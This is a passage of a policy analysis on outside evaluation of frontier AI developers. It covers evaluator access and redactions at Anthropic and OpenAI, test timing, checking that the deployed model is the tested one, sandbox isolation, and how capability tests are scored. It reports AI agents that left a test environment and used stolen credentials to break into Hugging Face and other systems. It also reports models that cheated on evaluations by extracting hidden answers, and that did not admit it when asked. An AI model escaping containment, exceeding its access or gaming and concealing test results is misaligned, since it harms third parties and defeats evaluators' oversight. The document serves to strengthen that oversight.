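Before October 2026, outside reviewers depended heavily on what the company told them. For a 2025 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions that METR's assessment was likely to depend on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions.

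On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when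 the stakes justify it.

Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier of Anthropic's scheme get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So the evaluator whose subject is closest to a prohibited capability has the least freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

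Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some unread. A more basic difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its examiner.

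### METR's November report and its redactions

A separate METR project shows how much an outsider can learn from internal data and how little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from using AI in research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

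METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because its access to inside data let it include models that the public hadn't seen.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms for this project allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several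 ways, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

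That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but companies also slant what they tell the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, Scripps News reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

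A regulator could avoid most of this problem by requiring the laboratory to send it the full report. McCandlish's argument is about competitors, so it doesn't apply to a regulator, though the regulator would need to store the report as carefully as the company does. The public could still get a redacted version with a note like METR's explaining what was missing.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

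OpenAI had already tried a stricter form of deep access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had done so.

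In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developers didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks). A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.
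- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, although it will also publish some findings.

The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
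| Anthropic, METR's study of progress | About 15 interviews, excluding the most sensitive topics | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Anthropic, METR's embedded team | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside a few categories | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR may criticise |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
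| OpenAI, Transluce | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

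Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the projects are very narrow. She says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview employees, which she values because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. thezvi points out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

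OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. The company also says the assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right that this is well short of what an employee can see. A narrow scope would matter less for testing a listed capability, because the entry already specifies what to test. But a laboratory that can speak only to approved staff may never hear about an odd result that would have changed its test. OpenAI's initial projects concern alignment and safeguards, so a regulator couldn't use any of them to decide whether a model has a prohibited capability.

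### The October dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

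In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports don't identify the information or the group that received it, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

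Whoever is right, an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs this way will probably say less to the next evaluator. The law could reduce this risk by stating what employees may tell an assigned laboratory and forbidding companies to punish them for it. A company could still dismiss someone who sold its secrets to a competitor.

### When to test

A single test just before release would miss models that a company uses only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were already using its most capable internal model for their work. Such a model may have access to the company's code and computers, and thieves could steal its weights before the public knows about it. The regulator should therefore require a test before a company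 uses a model internally, and another before release if the company has changed the model since.

Testing can start even earlier, on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. If a checkpoint scores high, the developer has time to secure the weights before the model becomes more capable. A low score doesn't show that the finished model will lack the capability, because later training may add it. OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run, so this access seems practical.

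After release, a test result can go out of date within days or weeks, even if the weights stay the same, because the company may relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of checks to the speed of change, with periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the product's behaviour. METR has also tried assessing companies at intervals instead of waiting for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents companies were using internally in those two months.

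New weights or powerful new tools should trigger a full test for prohibited capabilities. Between full tests, the regulator can make short unannounced checks, much as anti-doping officers do. Suppose a developer quietly sells an altered model on 30 days of the year. Twelve checks on random days would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one of those days, and 52 checks would have a 99% chance. Weekly checks are affordable only if they're automatic, and the regulator needs a reliable way to recognise the approved model.

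### Confirming that the deployed model is the tested one

Gambling regulators face the same problem with slot machines. When a laboratory approves a machine's software, it runs the program through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the program produces a completely different string. The regulator keeps the approved string as the software's signature, and an inspector can later recalculate it from the machine on the casino floor. If the two strings differ, the software isn't the version the laboratory approved.

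Heron's regulator records the same kind of signature for its weights, but checking it is harder. Heron runs on computers in the company's data centres, and an inspector who asks for the signature can't easily tell whether the company calculated it from the model that customers are using. Harmless engineering can also change the signature. A company may store each weight with fewer digits to save money, which changes the signature even though the model behaves almost identically. A signature for the weights also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model. The regulator would need to register those separately and require the company to report changes.

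An inspector who can't reach the computers can check whether the model customers use behaves like the tested one. Brundage and colleagues include such "statistical model signatures" in AAL-2. The laboratory could send the tested model a fixed set of prompts many times, record how often it gives each answer, and later send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to one prompt half the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. About 260 answers would detect the substitute with 90% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Using many prompts would make the comparison more sensitive.

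This method can also give misleading results. A company could fine-tune a model to be better at hacking and barely change its answers about cooking, so some of the prompts have to be about the listed capability. A new filter could change the answers even if the weights stay the same, so the regulator should treat a mismatch as a reason to inspect the company's computers, not as proof of a violation. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, could eventually give stronger proof, but Brundage and colleagues place it in AAL-4.

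### Keeping a test away from real systems

To test a model for intrusion, one of the prohibited capabilities, a laboratory switches off the model's safeguards, gives it hacking software and tells it to break into computers on simulated networks. If the model can reach the internet from those networks, it may attack real computers.

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

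Other incidents occurred that year, though not all are known to have begun in a test. Australian officials said an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took far too long to inform his government. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked some company websites and probed many others. OpenAI says it has since introduced faster monitoring and tougher security rules for engineers who test its systems.

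Outside laboratories run similar tests and could have similar accidents. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March to the account it uses for public models, and had probed its computers in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a laboratory that held Heron's weights would be a much more attractive target.

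These cases suggest several conditions that a laboratory should meet before a regulator accredits it to test dangerous capabilities:

- The test networks have no connection to the internet. If a task needs websites or outside software, the laboratory supplies copies.
- The model can't reach any real password or access key, including those of the laboratory's own staff.
- A separate team tries to break out of the test environment before the model goes in, and again after any change to it.
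- People monitor every run and can stop all copies of the model at once. They also end a run if the model starts to attack anything outside the agreed targets, even if it hasn't finished the test.
- The laboratory runs no more agents at a time than its staff can follow.
- If anything gets out, the laboratory tells the regulator and the owner of the affected system within 24 hours.
- The laboratory protects weights, test items and records against outside attackers, and hires someone to try to steal them.

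The limit on the number of agents should apply even if a laboratory uses another AI system to read the records and raise alarms, because the laboratory should have enough people to investigate those alarms. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team described in its report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

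Developers should meet the same conditions for their own tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's testing, so a rule that covered only independent laboratories would not have prevented the attack.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic. A copied website goes out of date, and a model may recognise a sealed network as a test and behave differently. A laboratory that wants more realism should build better copies rather than open a connection to the internet. Laboratories also have to control what the tests produce. If a model writes usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the transcript is as dangerous as the same answer given to a customer. The regulator will need that transcript if the developer appeals, so the laboratory can't delete it. It could keep one encrypted copy offline and require two people to open it.

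## Measuring whether a system has a listed capability

Once a laboratory has a model in a sealed test site, it must still turn the wording of a list entry into a result the regulator can act on. It states the claim, chooses tasks, decides how much effort to make, runs the model, grades the runs, estimates the uncertainty and writes a report. A mistake at any of these steps can put the model on the wrong side of a threshold. Many of these mistakes cause the laboratory to miss a capability, even when neither the developer nor the model is trying to hide anything.

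### Stating the claim

Before the first run, the laboratory should write down what it is testing and what it will conclude from each possible score. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a good example of a claim that states its conditions. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the model could use 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection. Tokens are the pieces of words a language model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long the model can work. Without the conditions on tokens and task type, the claim would be broader than the evidence for it.

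The laboratory also has to distinguish whether a model can do something at all, which one genuine success establishes, from how often it does so, which takes many runs to measure. For the intrusion entry, the laboratory tests whether the model can break into each network at least once, then counts the networks where it succeeded.

### Choosing tasks that work

Faulty tasks can make a capable model fail. A well-documented case is SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. A model has to fix each bug, and the fix must pass tests that the model can't see. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers checked 1,699 of the problems. OpenAI filtered out 68% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests might reject a correct fix. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 problems chosen for the new version, compared with 16% on the original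 benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of the benchmark, still had serious faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required details of one particular fix in 35.5% of the audited problems, and checked for features that the description never mentioned in 18.8%. One test required a function called "get_annotation", although the description didn't tell the model to use that name.

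The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that failed them all and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Someone who took that score at face value would have thought that the best models still couldn't handle about a fifth of such work. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so flaws are probably less common among the others.

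OpenAI also found an error in the other direction. All the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which means they had seen some of this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The two errors may not cancel out, because they affect different problems and models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

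The intrusion entry requires that two professional penetration testers can break into each network, to rule out impossible ones. The laboratory should also run the testers' attacks through the scoring program it will use for the model, because that program might reject a valid break-in. Suppose the program never records a success on 4 of the 20 networks. A model that can break into 30% of the other 16 would then score below the threshold of 5 about 45% of the time, compared with 24% if scoring worked on all 20.

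Tasks also have to resemble the harmful act. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but each of these tests a skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's main range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it, although an earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14.

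### Deciding how hard to try

Raising a model's token limit used to make little difference to its hacking scores, because the model soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that this changed around November 2025. Recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

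The effect was even clearer on the 32-step range. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that split 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts would have recorded ten failures, whereas one long attempt might have succeeded. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight limit prevents models from finishing the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14.

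In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the increase is even, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so the model would succeed about 17% of the time with 10 million tokens. With a threshold of 25%, the model would pass if a laboratory stopped at 10 million tokens but fail if it continued to 50 million.

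A laboratory can check whether it stopped too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out. If *y*(*B*) is the score in percentage points at budget *B*, the rate of improvement is

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log<sub>10</sub>2

*g* is the number of points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the trend continued. The researchers treat any value below 1 as levelling off. In AISI's example, *g* is about 18 at 50 million tokens, so the 30% result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

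A rule that testing must continue until the score levels off would be hard to apply to hacking. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. The regulator therefore needs a separate token budget for each listed capability, and for hacking it must choose a stopping point based on what an attacker could afford.

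Irregular suggests comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, a short run costs $2 and succeeds once in 100 tries, a medium run costs $10 and succeeds once in 10, and a long run costs $50 and succeeds once in 4. The costs per success are $200, $100 and $200. A criminal who would accept any victim would choose medium runs. An attacker targeting one particular hospital would care more about the chance of success and might pay for long runs. A regulator worried about the second kind of attacker should therefore also test budgets larger than the one with the lowest cost per success.

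The result also depends on how the model uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can see whether a break-in worked. It's less realistic for someone following a model's advice on culturing a pathogen, who may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

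Dividing the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and lowered the scores of some of the newest models. The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, can have an even larger effect. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. A laboratory should therefore try several scaffolds and several ways of dividing the tokens before it concludes that a model can't do something.

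The intrusion entry allows ten attempts per network but doesn't specify how long each can last, so the regulator should add a token budget to the testing conditions. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, ten attempts on each of 20 networks would cost about $2,000, and less than $12,000 at most. Attacks on whole networks would probably use more tokens than AISI's narrow tasks, but the total would still be small compared with the $1 million or more that a moderately deep audit costs, so the regulator has little reason to set a low token budget to save money.

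### How many runs to make

A laboratory will miss a capability if the model fails every run. If the model succeeds on a given run with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of missing the capability is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing ten runs in a row, but about a 34% chance of failing three in a row. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten in a row.

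McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts, which rules out most lucky guesses. That makes sense for comparing models, but a model that succeeds 30% of the time would miss this standard 53% of the time. In a test for a prohibited capability, it would be better to accept one success and have someone read the record of the run to check that it was genuine.

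A laboratory that sees only failures can calculate how high the success rate might still be. It looks for the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 30% after ten failures (26% without the approximation), 5% after 60, and 1% after 300. Even 1% may not be reassuring if attempts are easy to repeat, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

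Repeated runs on the same network reveal little about other networks. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts on each of the 20 networks. Dividing 3 by 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its average success rate per attempt on these networks. But if the regulator wants to know what share of similar networks the model could enter with ten attempts each, the sample size is only 20 and the upper bound is about 15%. Reducing that bound would require more networks rather than more attempts on the same 20.

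### Three and six successes in ten attempts

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model, supplied by Anthropic, succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed in three or more of ten attempts only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed in three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The table shows which threshold rules these results could support if a rule counts as met only when the whole interval is above the threshold.

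| Rule | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can finish the range at all | Met | Met |
| It succeeds in at least 5% of attempts | Met | Met |
| It succeeds in at least 25% of attempts | Undecided | Met, narrowly |
| It succeeds in at least half of attempts | Undecided | Undecided |

The results can't show that either version succeeds less than half the time, so a developer couldn't use them to prove that its model was below a 50% threshold. Ten attempts would establish a success rate above 50% only if the model succeeded in at least nine. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the confidence interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%. A regulator that wants a precise rate has to pay for about that many attempts, but ten may be enough if the entry is only about whether the model can do the task at all.

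The two results also don't establish that the newer version is better at this range. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the versions would have differed by at least this much about 37% of the time. The results on AISI's second range, a simulated attack on industrial controls called Cooling Tower, make an improvement more likely. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

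Counting completed steps would have given an earlier warning than counting finished attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the larger budget, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. A list that required notification once a model completed half the steps would have covered Opus 4.6 before any model had finished the attack.

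Neither version of Mythos Preview would be listed under the intrusion entry on this evidence. The entry requires an alarm that ends the attempt, but the range had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks it already had access to. AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

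### Grading a model that cheats

Even with enough runs, the result can depend on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. Sometimes it exploited bugs in the test environment, for example to extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

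METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies an invented rule that lists any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict on the estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not listed |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Listed |
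| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Listed |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher estimates are therefore extrapolations well beyond the longest task.

All three ways of scoring runs where the model cheated have a bias. Counting them as failures may understate a capability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

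METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. This judgment may well be right, but a regulator should be reluctant to clear a model on scores supplied by its developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

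In a test for a listed capability, the laboratory should treat a run with cheating as unfinished. Suppose the threshold is 5 of the 20 networks. A model breaks into 3 fairly and gets credit for 4 others by reading the password from the scoring program's files, so its true score could be anywhere from 3 to 7. The laboratory should fix the scoring program and repeat the test on those 4 networks. If the model keeps finding new shortcuts and time runs out, the laboratory should report the range and the regulator should act on the higher figure. Otherwise a developer would benefit from a model that cheats. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might prevent some of the cheating.

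To do any of this, the laboratory first has to notice the cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes attempted to cheat on hacking tests, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. AISI's staff read the run records and also use an automated monitor, which may miss some cases. A laboratory should budget for staff time to read the records as well as for tokens.

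### Automated tasks and trials with people

Automated tasks suit capabilities that a model can exercise by itself, such as computer intrusion. List entries on biological weapons often concern how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the usual safety filters switched off.

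Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models having made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain the difference. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

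The trial was too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator therefore can't infer from the lack of a significant difference that the models gave no dangerous help.

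The age of the models is another limit. Volunteers started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only in August 2025. Developers have released several generations since then. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, so a newer model that got these right might help much more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

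The volunteers may not have got the best out of the models either. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is good evidence of what ordinary novices got from AI in 2025, but a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models.

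The comparison also shows that automated tests can overstate how much a model helps novices. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet the models gave these novices only modest help. Unlike an expert, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, a novice may follow the wrong answer for a week. A regulator that relied on written tests alone could list models that make little difference in a laboratory.

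However, an eight-week trial with 153 people is impractical before every release. A regulator could use automated tests for each new model and run an uplift trial perhaps once a year. The laboratory would run the same automated tests on the models in the trial, to learn how test scores correspond to real help. If a later model scored much higher than those models, the regulator should stop relying on the old trial and either order a new one or provisionally treat the model as having the listed capability.

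### Reporting what the test found

A second laboratory should be able to repeat the test from the report, so the report should include the exact model version, the scaffold, the number of runs, the token budget, whether the model received feedback and how the first laboratory treated cheating. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score across a range of token budgets instead of at a single one. A regulator can then see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.

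Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the intrusion entry, one assumption would be that few attackers can spend more than the tested budget. AISI points out that large budgets become more accessible as the price of tokens falls. If the price fell by 90%, an attacker could buy ten times as many tokens for the same money, and a pass based on the old budget should expire.

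The wording matters most when the result is negative, because a failure may come from a small token budget, a faulty task or an unsuitable scaffold rather than from the model. More runs reduce the effect of chance but can't correct for these causes. If a laboratory had run Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each, all ten runs would have failed, and the laboratory could have calculated an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for runs of 10 million tokens, but the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens each.

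The first version of the model failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the simulated network and never really faced the industrial controls. AISI therefore warned that the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Reporting only a "no" would have given the regulator the wrong impression.

Heron's testers faced the same choice of wording when its score stood at 4 of 20. They would have been wrong to report that Heron did not have the capability, since it broke into 9 once the networks looked like ordinary work. They could have reported accurately that Heron broke into 4 of 20 networks with its safeguards off, given ten attempts on each and a stated number of tokens per attempt, and that they had not yet tried disguising the test.

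The time available limits how much effort a laboratory can put into a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, the biosecurity group, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A regulator shouldn't accept a negative result if the test ran out of time while the score was still rising.

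## Detecting masking and evasion

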